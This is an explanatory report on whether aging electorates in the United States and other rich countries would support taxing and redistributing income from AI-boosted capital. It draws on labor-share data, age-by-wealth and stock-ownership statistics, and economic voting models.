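# Aging electorates and the politics of redistributing AI capital income

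## What is AI capital income, and why does it matter how old the voters are?

AI capital income is the money people receive because they own something that artificial intelligence makes more valuable. They may own part of a company that builds AI systems, a supplier of chips or data centers, or an ordinary firm whose profits rise once it uses AI. The money comes as profits, dividends, interest or capital gains (increases in an asset's price). Labor income is the wages, salaries and benefits, such as employer health insurance, that people receive for working. Economists call the part of national income that goes to workers the labor share, and the rest the capital share.

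Governments in rich countries depend heavily on taxing work. If AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, governments may want to tax those owners more and share out the proceeds, and in a democracy they need votes to do it. A growing share of voters are 65 or older. Most of them no longer live on wages, and as a group they own a large share of the stock market.

### Where a dollar of AI revenue goes

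Suppose a law firm pays one dollar to the developer of a language model. The developer pays its engineers and buys computing time from a cloud company that owns the data centers. The cloud company pays its technicians and buys chips from a chip maker, which pays its own staff and suppliers. At each step, some of the money goes to workers, and whatever is left after costs belongs to shareholders.

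In an invented example, the developer spends 20 cents of each dollar of revenue on staff and 60 on computing, and keeps 20. Of the 60 cents it receives, the cloud company spends 10 on staff and 30 on chips, and keeps 20. The chip maker spends 10 on staff and keeps 20. In total, workers receive 40 cents and owners 60. Real proportions differ from company to company. When a developer spends more than its revenue, its investors cover the loss and gain only if their shares rise in price.

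The chain leaves out the customer. If the law firm spends one dollar on AI in place of three dollars of a paralegal's wages, its own profits rise by two dollars, at least until its competitors do the same and fees fall. Overall, labor income has fallen by $2.60 and capital income has risen by the same amount. Most of that increase goes to the law firm, which is not an AI company, so a tax on AI developers alone would miss it.

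### What has happened to the labor share, and what is forecast

American workers received 52.8 percent of the nonfarm business sector's output in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was then the lowest share in a series that begins in 1947. The newsletter Popular Information compares it with 63.9 percent in early 2000, but the older figure predates later data revisions, so the 11-point gap is approximate. The share fell to a new low of 52.7 percent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau. This was 1.6 percent (a little under one percentage point) lower than a year earlier, as the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series shows.

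A second measure is employees' pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, the sum of all incomes earned in the country. This share fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while corporate profits rose from 6 percent to nearly 12 percent (Fortune, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, the workers' share was 49.6 percent. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), workers look set to receive less than half of American income over 2026 as a whole, which has not happened in any other year since 1929.

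The labor share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour and prices combined. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 3.7 percent but fell 0.1 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.2 percent. Corporate profits meanwhile grew fast. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) records an increase of $384.0 billion in the second quarter and another $206.0 billion in the third. These figures cover every corporation in the country and don't show AI profits separately.

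Not all of the decline in labor's share of income is a transfer from workers to distant shareholders. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, a newsletter post by econjared, credits the economists Zidar and Zwick with tracing about a third of it to a change in tax behavior, in which doctors, consultants and financiers who own their firms now take as profit what they once took as salary. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, objects that income other than wages is not all profit, since the national accounts also include items such as the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Gross figures also include the money that firms must set aside to replace worn-out equipment, which owners cannot spend and which grows as companies buy more computer hardware.

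AI has probably caused little of the fall in labor's share so far. Union decline and globalization, which GDN Online lists among the long-run causes, were under way decades before companies sold language models. In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) compared the latest drop with earlier ones and found a similar pattern, both in its timing over the business cycle and in how much came from activity moving between parts of the economy. Audoly told S&P Global (2026) that the share seems to be coming down "across all industries". One would not expect that from AI, which some industries have adopted far faster than others. S&P Global's article does predict a further decline, but the reason it gives is that inflation is outpacing wages.

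A large shift of income from labor to capital caused by AI is still a forecast, and the economists who study it treat it as a scenario. People may keep paying for some things because a human made them. If output grows quickly enough, wages could even rise in dollars while falling as a share of total income.

### The instruments

The fiscal worry is that the economy can grow much faster than the tax base if a growing share of output goes to data center owners (Fortune, September 2026). *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) examines which taxes would work best in that case. It distinguishes two kinds of return on capital. The normal return is the minimum investors need in order to invest, so taxing it discourages investment. Any return above that is rent, such as a monopolist's extra profit or the income from a site or dataset that nobody can reproduce. A government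 can tax rent heavily without losing the investment if it can tell rent from the normal return, which is hard in practice.

Five instruments come up again and again in the debate.

- A corporate tax takes a percentage of a company's profit. Companies may deduct interest and the wear of their equipment, so the tax roughly spares the normal return and falls mainly on rent.
- A capital gains tax takes a percentage of the increase in an asset's price, usually when the owner sells. An owner who never sells may never pay, and in the United States heirs generally owe no income tax on gains that built up before the death.
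- A wealth tax takes a percentage of what a person owns, sold or unsold. Its rates look lower than they are: 2 percent a year on shares that return 5 percent takes two fifths of the return.
- A levy on computing or AI use can work in two ways. If it falls on chips and data centers it is a tax on capital, and if it falls on the AI services that households buy, for example per token (the fragment of text in which developers measure a model's output), it is a tax on consumption.
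- A transfer of shares to a public wealth fund makes the public a part owner. The fund's returns then pay for services or for a dividend to residents, and they rise and fall with the fortunes of the companies.

### Korinek and Lockwood's stages

Korinek and Lockwood hold that in today's economy, governments do best to rely on broad consumption taxes and taxes on earnings. They then describe two later stages. In stage 1, machines have taken over most work, but people are still the consumers. In stage 2, autonomous systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, produce most of the output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes.

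| | Tax on labor income | Tax on consumption | Tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current economy | main role | supporting role | supporting role |
| Stage 1: little human labor | irrelevant | main role | supporting role |
| Stage 2: AGI dominates | irrelevant | irrelevant | main role |

The first column comes from a formula for the most that a tax on labor can raise, as a fraction of national output. That maximum is *s* / (1 + *εs*), where *s* is the labor share and *ε* is the elasticity of labor supply, which measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is about 42 percent of output with a labor share of 53 percent, and about 25 percent with a labor share of 29 percent. All American taxes together raise roughly 25 percent of output now, and raising that much from labor alone in the second case would require taxing wages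 at about 87 percent. The maximum approaches zero as the labor share does.

Consumption taxes take over in stage 1 because they tax spending regardless of where the money came from. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a constant 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent levy on the wealth people hold when the tax begins. It falls equally on money spent now and money spent later, so it does not penalize saving. A tax on the normal return to capital does, and Korinek and Lockwood prove that in their model a government could replace that tax with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off.

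The proof needs strong assumptions, including that everyone can borrow freely and that differences in people's earning power never change. Some specialists also don't accept the practical conclusion. Korinek and Lockwood themselves cite Diamond and Saez, who in 2011 recommended taxing capital income without exempting the normal return. Even within the model, some tax on capital becomes worthwhile if evasion or administrative cost limits the consumption tax.

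The equivalence is awkward for a country with many retired people, because a retiree who lives on savings has few wages left to tax but pays the levy on existing wealth in full, a little with every purchase. Korinek and Lockwood pair the tax with an equal payment to every person, so a pensioner who spends less than the average would still receive more than they pay, but a well-off one would not.

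In stage 2 the consumption tax also fails, because AI systems that reinvest nearly everything buy little that it covers. The government then has to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, where taking too much now leaves less for later. In their simplest version, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. That rate applies to the capital stock as well as the year's return on it, so the tax resembles a wealth tax on AI more than an ordinary income tax. The best rate depends on the assumptions, and rises to about 11 percent when people are less willing to postpone consumption and AI capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax.

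For the years before stage 1, they favor broad ownership through public wealth funds, voluntary pledges by AI companies to share exceptional profits, or grants of shares to individuals. These arrangements pay little if AI profits turn out small and a lot if they turn out large, so nobody has to predict which will happen.

### How old the voters are

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a planner rather than an elected government chooses the best tax for everyone. Real governments answer to electorates that are older than the population as a whole and still aging. People over 65 made up 9 percent of the US population in 1960 and 18 percent in 2024, according to the Vox article *Older voters are gaining power. Young people are paying the price* (2025). The other four countries in the table below have older populations, Japan's by a wide margin. Their figures come from national statistics and are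 rounded.

| Country | Residents aged 65 and over | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% (2024) | about 25% by 2060 |
| United Kingdom | about 19% (2022) | about 27% by 2072 |
| Germany | about 23% (2024) | about 25% aged 67 and over by 2035 |
| France | about 22% (2025) | about 29% by 2070 |
| Japan | about 29% (2024) | about 39% by 2070 |

These percentages understate older people's share of voters because they include children. People over 65 make up about 23 percent of American adults, but they made up 29 percent of the 2024 electorate, according to the Vox article. Turnout accounts for much of the difference. In the Census Bureau's survey after that election, about 75 percent of citizens aged 65 and over said they had voted, compared with about 48 percent of those aged 18 to 24.

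Japan's gap is wider. In the 2021 general election, about 71 percent of people in their sixties voted, compared with about 37 percent of people in their twenties. Turnout was lower again among people aged 70 and over, at about 62 percent. French turnout also rises with age and then drops among the very old. In Germany, overall turnout passed 80 percent in 2025, which leaves less room for a gap, but people aged 60 and over (a lower cut-off than elsewhere) already made up about 42 percent of eligible voters. Britain publishes no official turnout figures by age, so researchers rely on surveys. Vlandas (2023), in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*, points to higher registration as well as higher turnout among older people there.

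The number of older voters matters mainly if they want different things from everyone else. Vlandas argues that they often do, more because of their economic position than their age or generation. They have left the labor market, they live on state pensions and income from assets, and they have fewer years in which to benefit from long-term public investment. A recession in which younger people lose their jobs affects them less. By the same reasoning, a fall in wages caused by AI would not directly affect most of them.

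Some American states have recently changed their taxes in ways that fit this account. According to the Vox article, Texas, Colorado, Iowa and Pennsylvania have cut property taxes specifically for homeowners aged 65 and over since 2022. Other states have stopped taxing Social Security benefits, the federal old-age pension. Illinois has long exempted retirement income, and households earning over $175,000 received 60 percent of the benefit. These examples are suggestive evidence at best, because several states cut property taxes for homeowners of every age in the same years, and a law that favors older people may have passed for reasons other than their votes.

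Older voters cannot decide much by themselves either, and their power to block a tax depends as much on their unity as on their numbers. If they cast 29 percent of the votes and all opposed a tax, it would still pass with support from just over 70 percent of other voters. If they split 60 to 40 against it, 54 percent of the others would be enough.

If voters aged 65 and over follow their financial self-interest, they could either block or support taxes on AI capital income that pay for benefits to everyone. Older people as a group own a lot of stock, so a tax on the returns would make them poorer, and they turn out to vote, so they might block it. But relatively few older people may own most of that stock. If most own little, the typical older voter would gain more from a payment to every resident than the tax would cost them, and should vote for the policy.

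## Who owns the shares that gain from AI, by age and within each age group?

Households headed by someone aged 70 or over own nearly two fifths of the shares and mutual funds that American households hold outside workplace pension plans, but many households in this age group own no shares at all. The United States has unusually good data on both points.

### How the Federal Reserve divides up household wealth

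The US Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts estimate each quarter how wealth is distributed among households. They combine two sources. The Financial Accounts give the total value of households' homes, shares, deposits and debts each quarter, but not which households hold them. The Survey of Consumer Finances records what several thousand families own and owe, but only every three years.

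The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes three steps. Statisticians first make the two sources' definitions match. They then turn the survey into quarterly figures by interpolating between surveys and forecasting beyond the latest one. Finally, they calculate the fraction of each asset that each group owns and multiply it by the national total. If older households own 40 percent of the shares in the adjusted survey, and the national total is $50 trillion, the accounts assign them $20 trillion.

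The Fed released its 2025 survey only in October 2026, so estimates published before then for quarters in 2025 and 2026 are partly extrapolated from the 2022 survey. The accounts also classify each household by the age of one member, and they leave out the right to future Social Security payments, which is many retirees' most valuable asset.

### The totals, and how they have changed

Americans aged 55 and over hold about $140 trillion, roughly three quarters of the country's household net worth (assets minus debts), according to *The great Boomer hoard* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Their wealth grew by more than 20 percent in two years because of a stock market rally driven by AI. Households aged 55 to 69 hold 41 percent of household wealth and those under 40 hold 6.5 percent, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. *Baby boomers have now ‘gobbled up’ nearly one-third of America’s wealth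 share* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that households over 70 held 31 percent in 2025, up from 19 percent in 1989.

Share ownership has shifted further toward older households. Those aged 70 and over owned 18.9 percent of household equities and mutual funds in 1990 and 38.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025, according to the chart site Voronoi. Their holdings were then worth $19.9 trillion. The 2025 percentage may change once the Fed adds its 2025 survey to the accounts.

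It also overstates older people's share of the whole stock market, because it leaves out workplace savings plans such as 401(k)s, where people who are still working hold much of their stock. The accounts group those plans with traditional pensions in a separate category, pension entitlements. These entitlements tend to be largest around retirement age and to shrink as retirees draw on them.

Part of the rise since 1990 came from growth in the proportion of older households. Census Bureau counts suggest that people aged 70 and over headed about 15 percent of households in 1990 and about 21 percent now. If their average holding had stayed the same relative to the national average, their share of equities would have risen to about 26 percent. So about a third of the increase is due to there being more older households, and the rest to those households owning more, relative to the national average,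 than their predecessors did.

The economist Edward Wolff studied the longer period from 1983 to 2022 and found that the relative wealth of households aged 75 and over rose sharply, while that of every other age group fell. His abstract lists homeownership, stocks and mortgage debt as the main factors. The blog Exploring the Problem Space reproduces the abstract in *Wealth and Age Part III The Role of Financial Assets*.

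Some of the gap between old and young is an age effect, since someone who has saved for forty years will usually have more than someone who has saved for five. Some of it is a cohort effect, which comes from when people were born. Many baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964, by the definition in the Federal Reserve's *Distribution of Household Wealth in the U.S. since 1989*) bought homes in the 1970s and then benefited from decades of rising house and share prices, which later generations may not see.

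Boomers owned about 54 percent of stocks in early 2025, worth more than $25 trillion, while millennials owned about 8 percent, according to an analysis of Fed data that Rogelberg cites. These figures are not comparable with those for the over-70s, because the youngest boomers were 60 or 61 in 2025 and many were still working.

*Economic Heterogeneity Indicators* (Chakrabarti, Emanuel and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York) found that wealth per household grew especially fast among people under 40 between 2019 and the end of 2025, mainly because of financial assets. They started with so little that the gap with older households remains very wide. The growth estimate may also be revised down, since the 2025 survey found that the median wealth of families under 35 had fallen by 23 percent in three years.

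### Rich and poor within the same age group

The survey describes the typical older household better than the national totals do. In the table below, the median is the net worth of the family in the middle of its group, and the mean is the group's total net worth divided by the number of families. The figures are in 2025 dollars and come from FitzGerald (2026), *The Fed Says Americans 75 and Older Are Now the Richest Age*.

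| Age of family head | Median net worth, 2025 | Mean net worth, 2025 | Change in median since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | $33,000 | $135,400 | −23% |
| 65 to 74 | $431,300 | $1,897,600 | −4% |
| 75 and over | $504,900 | $1,962,200 | +37% |
| All families | $215,900 | $1,241,500 | +2% |

*Median Net Worth by Age, According to the Fed* (Beren, 2026) puts the median net worth of families aged 45 to 54 at $253,700. The typical family aged 75 or over has about twice that. In 2022, families aged 65 to 74 still had more than the oldest group. The Fed attributes the oldest group's gain mainly to rising retirement accounts.

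In both older groups, mean wealth is about four times the median because a few very rich families pull it up. About 18 million households have a head aged 75 or over, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. Multiplying that number by mean wealth gives a total of about $35 trillion. If each household had the median, the total would be about $9 trillion. These figures understate the inequality because the survey deliberately excludes the 400 richest Americans on the Forbes list.

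Shares are distributed even more unequally. In the 2022 survey, about two fifths of families aged 65 to 74 and about half of those aged 75 or over owned no shares in any form. Yet $19.9 trillion divided equally among all households aged 70 and over would be more than $700,000 each.

Ownership is similarly concentrated in the population as a whole. The richest 1 percent of households own about 51 percent of equities and mutual funds (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The richest tenth own 88 percent of household stocks held outside retirement accounts (Liverance 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American*). The poorer half owned 1.1 percent of equities and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026 (FRED, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom*). That leaves roughly 11 percent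 for the two fifths of households in between.

A typical older family is in that middle group. The median net worth of the richest tenth of families rose by 31 percent in three years, to $3.6 million in 2025, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). That is about seven times the median for families aged 75 and over.

Older Americans are therefore "capital owners" as a group, but the label doesn't fit many of them individually. It is most misleading for the half of people over 75 who own no shares. Many others own capital mostly in the form of a house, along with a modest retirement account.

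### What each kind of asset has to do with AI

Stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*. Exposure to stocks is very uneven among older households.

**Shares held directly.** Someone who owns Nvidia or Microsoft stock gains immediately when AI profits raise its price. Across all ages, only 19 percent of families owned individual shares in 2025, down from 21 percent in 2022 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). These owners held a median of $30,000 and a mean of $524,300. When share trading by phone took off between 2019 and 2022, direct ownership rose in every age group except the over-75s, according to the personal finance site HumbleDollar. Older owners often bought long ago and have large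 untaxed gains, so they have a reason not to sell and a particular interest in how the government taxes gains at death.

More people own shares through retirement accounts than directly, including many who have never picked a stock. Counting all forms of ownership, 56 percent of families owned some stock in 2025. In the 2022 survey, only about half of families aged 65 to 74 had a retirement account. Among those that did, the median balance was about $200,000 and the mean about $609,000, in 2022 dollars. About two in five families aged 75 and over had an account, with a median balance of about $130,000. Some of the older families without an account had already spent theirs, while others never had one.

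The people with the most to gain or lose in these accounts may be a little younger. *Average Retirement Savings by Age, According to the Fed* (FitzGerald, 2026) reports that account holders aged 55 to 64 had a mean balance of $670,200 in 2025, compared with $48,400 for those under 35. These averages leave out families with no account.

Savings plans usually move people out of shares as they get older, so less of an older saver's account depends on AI. Vanguard's target-date funds, a common default in workplace plans, hold about 90 percent of a 30-year-old's money in shares, 50 percent at age 65 and 30 percent from about age 72. About three fifths of those shares are American. In autumn 2025, JPMorgan analysts counted 30 AI-linked companies that made up 44 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If the fund's American shares have the same mix, AI-linked companies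 make up about 24 percent of the account at age 30, 13 percent at 65 and 8 percent at 72. The true figures are a little higher, because the foreign shares include chip makers such as Taiwan's TSMC.

For a 65-year-old with $200,000 in savings, this comes to about $26,000 in AI-linked companies. A retiree who notices this stake may care about it more than its size suggests. In the 2026 California campaign, retirement savings became part of the argument over taxing billionaires. But the stake is small compared with a house or a lifetime of Social Security payments. Retirees who keep all their savings in an S&P 500 index fund have a much larger share at risk in AI-linked companies.

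Falling share prices would also hurt older shareholders. Losses in one week of early November 2026 came to about $3 trillion, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). A 30-year-old worker has decades to wait for a recovery, but an 80-year-old may have to sell shares to pay for care.

A traditional, or defined-benefit, pension promises a set income for life, usually based on salary and years of service. The pension fund may own a lot of AI stock, but the pensioner's monthly payment normally stays the same when those shares rise. Gains go first to the employer or government that sponsors the pension, which can then contribute less, and losses in a crash also fall first on the sponsor. Retired teachers and police officers can therefore look like large capital owners in the Fed's accounts without receiving much AI capital income.

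Social Security depends less on the stock market, since it pays current retirees mostly out of taxes on current wages. The average retired worker received about $2,070 a month at the start of 2026. Buying the same inflation-protected income for 20 years would cost roughly $400,000 at a real interest rate of 2 percent, almost as much as the median net worth of a family aged 65 to 74. This benefit gives retirees an interest in high wages more than in high profits.

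About four in five Americans aged 65 and over own their homes, and most of them have paid off the mortgage. Median home equity among homeowners of all ages was $201,000 in 2022, according to HumbleDollar. AI may raise house prices where well-paid AI workers live, as in San Francisco, but a homeowner in Ohio gets little from Nvidia's profits. A broad wealth tax could still fall on that owner if it counted housing and set a low threshold. A tax on corporate profits or large shareholdings would mostly miss them.

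The largest individual fortunes from AI are the stakes of founders and early investors, most of whom are not old. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is 42, Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin are both 53, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia is 63. Larry Ellison of Oracle, who is 82, is an exception. While an AI developer remains private, its shares belong mostly to founders, employees, venture capital funds and corporate backers, and ordinary savers own part of it only indirectly. For example, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, so anyone with an S&P 500 fund owned a very small piece. A tax aimed at founders would take little directly from retirees, though it could affect them if it lowered share prices.

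### Britain, Germany and Japan

The American pattern does not necessarily hold in other countries. Share ownership is much lower in Britain, France, Germany and Canada, according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023), so older people there may be wealthy without owning many shares.

Homes and private pensions make up about three quarters of household wealth in Britain, and financial assets outside pensions only about a seventh, according to Office for National Statistics surveys. About three quarters of English households aged 65 and over own their home outright. Many current pensioners also have a traditional pension from a former employer, and the private funds behind those pensions now hold mostly bonds. These pensioners' incomes barely change when AI shares rise. Younger workers are more directly exposed to share prices because their employers mostly offer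 invested accounts instead.

German pensioners own even less of the market. About 12 million people in Germany held shares or equity funds in 2024, roughly one in six of those aged 14 and over, according to Deutsches Aktieninstitut, an association that promotes share ownership. Fewer than half of German households own their home, and households keep well over a third of their financial assets in cash and bank deposits. State pensions, funded by workers' contributions and general taxes, provide more than half the income of people aged 65 and over.

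Japan has the oldest population of the three. Its households keep about half of their financial assets in currency and deposits, compared with about an eighth in the United States, according to the Bank of Japan. They hold little in shares, but people aged 60 and over own around three fifths of all household financial assets. A public pension is the only income for about two in five of the older households that receive one.

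Most of the largest AI companies are American, and their profits go mainly to shareholders in the United States. German and Japanese pensioners receive less AI capital income than American pensioners do, and their governments have less of it to tax within their borders.

### What passes to the next generation

Older people's wealth will eventually pass to others. In a widely quoted estimate, which Rogelberg repeats, the research firm Cerulli Associates projects that $124 trillion will change hands in the United States through 2048, with about $105 trillion going to heirs and $18 trillion to charity. The estimate depends on future asset prices, so a long AI boom would raise it and a crash would reduce it. Care costs could also use up part of what people intend to leave.

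Much of the inherited money will not reach young people soon. Cerulli expects about $54 trillion to pass first to surviving spouses, mostly widows, which will keep large shareholdings with older voters for longer. Over the whole period, Cerulli expects millennials to inherit about $46 trillion and Generation X, born from 1965 to 1980, about $39 trillion, though Generation X will receive more in the first ten years.

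Inheritance will also reproduce much of the inequality among today's older households. Cerulli estimates that the richest 2 percent of households will leave about half of the $124 trillion. In 2025, 91 heirs inherited a record $297.8 billion, an average of more than $3 billion each, according to a UBS report that Rogelberg cites. Only about one American family in five has ever received an inheritance, according to the Fed's surveys. People who inherit from parents in their eighties or nineties are often in their fifties or sixties and close to retirement themselves.

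## What would older voters want if they voted only for their own income?

Economists have been modeling selfish voters for half a century. Their models leave out loyalty, fairness and habit, but they show who would gain from each policy. Some predict that an older electorate would lead to lower taxes on capital, while others predict higher ones.

### A median voter who earns less than average

Most of this work starts from *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981). People in its model differ only in how productive they are. The government taxes everyone's earnings at the same rate and pays the revenue out in equal amounts, so anyone who earns less than the average receives more than they pay. The rate that wins a majority is the one the median voter prefers, here the person in the middle of the income ranking, because poorer people want a rate at least as high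 and richer people want one no higher.

Very high earners pull average earnings above the median, so the median voter wants some redistribution. But voters in the model also know that people work less when they keep less of their pay, which stops them from demanding complete equality. The median voter's preferred rate satisfies

*ȳ* − *y* + *t* × (d*ȳ*/d*t*) = 0

where *t* is the tax rate, *ȳ* is average earnings and *y* is the median voter's own earnings. The difference *ȳ* − *y* measures what the median voter gains from a higher rate if nobody changes their hours. The last term is negative, and measures the revenue that disappears because people work less.

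Suppose that without any tax the average worker would earn $60,000 and the median voter $40,000, and that each percentage point of tax reduces everyone's earnings by 1 percent of what they would earn untaxed. The median voter then chooses a rate of 25 percent. Someone with average earnings wants no tax, while someone with no earnings wants 50 percent, the rate that raises the most money.

In this model a retiree is a person with no earnings, so more retirees mean more votes for taxing wages. The model has no capital. Meltzer and Richard noted that some retirees who favor redistribution also favor low taxes on capital and property, but they did not work out what follows from this.

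The evidence for the basic prediction that more inequality leads to more redistribution is weak. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) point out in *Inequality and the Size of Government* that the United States has more unequal incomes than the Scandinavian countries but a smaller public sector. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government* tested the prediction on American states from 1979 to 1991 and found little support for it.

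### Voters near retirement and the size of pensions

In 1975, the economist Edgar Browning argued that age affects how people vote on pay-as-you-go pensions such as Social Security, where current workers pay for current retirees. Middle-aged workers cannot get back their past contributions, so when they vote on a larger pension, they compare only their future contributions with the whole of the extra pension.

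Galasso and Profeta (2002), in *The political economy of social security*, explain the argument with a model of three generations: young, middle-aged and old. If the generations are equal in size and each worker pays in $1, each retiree receives $2. A young worker will pay in $2 over two stages of life and receive $2 back, so the money earns nothing. A middle-aged worker has only $1 left to pay and will also receive $2, a return of 100 percent, or about 3.5 percent a year if each stage of life lasts 20 years. The middle-aged therefore side with the old whenever their other investments return less than that, and together they outvote the young.

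Retirees do even better because they pay no further contributions. The IEA (2016), a free-market think tank in London, describes their return on a vote for higher pensions as infinite. In *The US Social Security*, Galasso calculated the median voter's return at American presidential elections from 1964 to 1996. According to Galasso and Profeta, the return for a 44-year-old almost always exceeded that on alternative investments.

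The argument holds only if voters believe that the larger pension will last. A young worker who expects a later government to abolish it expects only to pay for it. The argument also leaves out a second benefit to people with savings. Workers who expect a good pension may save less, which makes capital scarcer and raises the return on it. Galasso and Profeta review some models that rely on this effect, but note that nobody had yet tested how much it matters.

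Low-paid workers can also have reason to side with the old, because many pension systems give them a higher return on their contributions than they give the well paid. *No country for young people* (Dotti, 2024), a paper mainly about immigration, models a similar alliance. Older and poorer voters both support more public spending and higher taxes on earnings, since neither group pays much of those taxes.

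All of these arguments depend on older voters no longer paying the tax in question. That is true of a tax on wages but not of a tax on share returns.

### Why aging can raise taxes on capital

Razin, Sadka and Swagel (2004), in *Capital Income Taxation under Majority Voting with Aging Population*, worked out what happens when retirees are the ones who pay. People in their model work in the first period of life and live on their savings in the second. A flat tax on capital income pays for an equal grant to every person, young or old. At any moment only the old have capital income, so the grant is the tax on their savings divided among the whole population. A retiree gains from the tax if

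*s* < *S* / (2 + *n*)

where *s* is the retiree's own savings, *S* is the average retiree's savings, and *n* is the growth of the population from one generation to the next. If *n* is zero, half the population is retired, and a retiree gains with less than half of the average retiree's savings. If *n* is 1, each generation is twice as large as the one before, a third of the population is retired, and the threshold is one third.

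Workers have no capital income yet and outnumber retirees as long as the population grows. If they could vote again in the next period, they would tax capital income at 100 percent now and lower the rate before they retired. Razin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a new rate lasts for two periods, so workers expect to pay it themselves in old age.

Aging then makes the tax more attractive to workers, because there are more retirees to pay it and fewer workers to share the proceeds. For every dollar the average retiree pays, a worker receives 33 cents in the growing population and 50 cents in the stable one. The tax on capital can therefore rise as the population ages, even though a retiree with average savings always votes against it.

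Aging has the opposite effect on support for a tax on wages, because more of each worker's tax goes to retirees. Earlier work by the three economists found lower labor taxes and smaller transfers where dependents made up more of the population. That finding has not held up well. *The Aging Population and the Size of the Welfare State* (2008) attributes the correlation to counting children as dependents. Luo (2018), in *Essays on Inequality and Fiscal Policy*, cites three studies that find larger welfare states in older populations.

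The evidence on capital taxes comes from ten European countries between 1970 and 1996. Razin and colleagues estimate that the tax rate on capital income was 2 to 3.5 points higher for each additional percentage point of older people in the population, depending on the statistical method. The data are thin, with 169 observations, including seven years for Spain and 27 each for Germany and Britain. The estimates account for permanent differences between countries, but a government with more pensions to pay might raise capital taxes because it needs the money, whoever is voting. That explanation is hard to separate from the model's with these data.

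In practice, many governments tax wages and capital income together. Razin and Sadka (2004), in *Aging and the Welfare State*, modeled a single income tax on both. Under such a tax, retirees no longer vote as a bloc, because those with large savings oppose it and those with small savings may want it. The result depends on the skills, and so the incomes, of the worker and the retiree whose votes decide the outcome. In the simulations, aging raised the tax when that worker was unskilled and that retiree was skilled. It lowered the tax when the worker was skilled, whether or not the retiree was. When both were unskilled, the model generally had no stable outcome.

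Workers who want retirees to pay more can also vote for taxes on consumption. In Luo's model, a working-age median voter responds to an aging population by voting to shift taxes from income to consumption, because retirees pay consumption taxes but little tax on earnings. International data from 1990 to 2014 fit this prediction. Governments relied less on income taxes relative to consumption taxes where more of the population was retired. If the same thing happens as AI spreads, aging could help bring about the consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend for an economy with little human labor.

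### Two effects of age in the United States

Models with two-period lives describe saving crudely. In *Demographics and the politics of capital taxation in a life-cycle economy*, Mateos-Planas (2009) instead divides American adults into twelve age groups from 20 to 80. People start adulthood with no savings, save through middle age and spend their savings later. The government spends a fixed 22 percent of output, with 15 percent going to public services and 7 percent to equal payments to everyone. It funds this spending with separate taxes on wages and capital income, so a lower tax on capital means a higher tax on wages. Voters choose both rates again in every period, knowing that later voters will do the same.

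In a simplified version of the model, the government needs half of output and half of all income comes from capital, so the tax rates on capital and wages must add up to 100 percent. A voter with average income chooses 50 percent for each. A richer voter saves more, so chooses a lower rate on capital and a higher one on wages.

In the full model, the decisive voter is older than the median adult, who was just under 41 in 1990. Mateos-Planas weighted each age group's political influence based on turnout and the ages of members of Congress, then adjusted the weights so that the model matched actual tax rates in the 1980s and 1990s. This produced a decisive voter aged 46.8, with roughly average wealth.

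Aging has two opposing effects on how people vote on capital taxes. It makes the decisive voter older, and older voters own more capital, so they want a lower tax on it. But an older population also has more savers and fewer workers, so capital becomes plentiful and labor scarce, which raises wages and lowers the return on capital. Voters of any given age then save less and have less to lose from a tax on capital.

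The period from 1965 to 1990 is a useful test because the median age of American adults fell from 43.8 to 40.7 as the baby boomers grew up. The average tax rate on capital income fell from 38 percent in the late 1960s to 33 percent after 1983, while the rate on wages rose from 17 to 24 percent. Younger voters own less, so the first effect alone should have raised the tax on capital income. The model reproduces most of the change in rates, as the table shows. The table's last column keeps the decisive voter's age at 46.8, which leaves only the effect that works through wages and returns.

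| Population of | Age of decisive voter | Tax on wages | Tax on capital income | Tax on capital income, decisive voter kept at 46.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 48.1 | 22% | 40% | 66% |
| 1990 | 46.8 | 24% | 33% | 33% |
| 2025 (projected) | 49.1 | 11% | 66% | 85% |

The match for 1990 isn't evidence for the model, because Mateos-Planas fitted the model to that period. The 1965 result does test it, but that is only one test, and other things changed between 1965 and 1990. When Mateos-Planas added the growth of government to the model, demographic change accounted for about two thirds of the fall in capital taxes relative to labor taxes.

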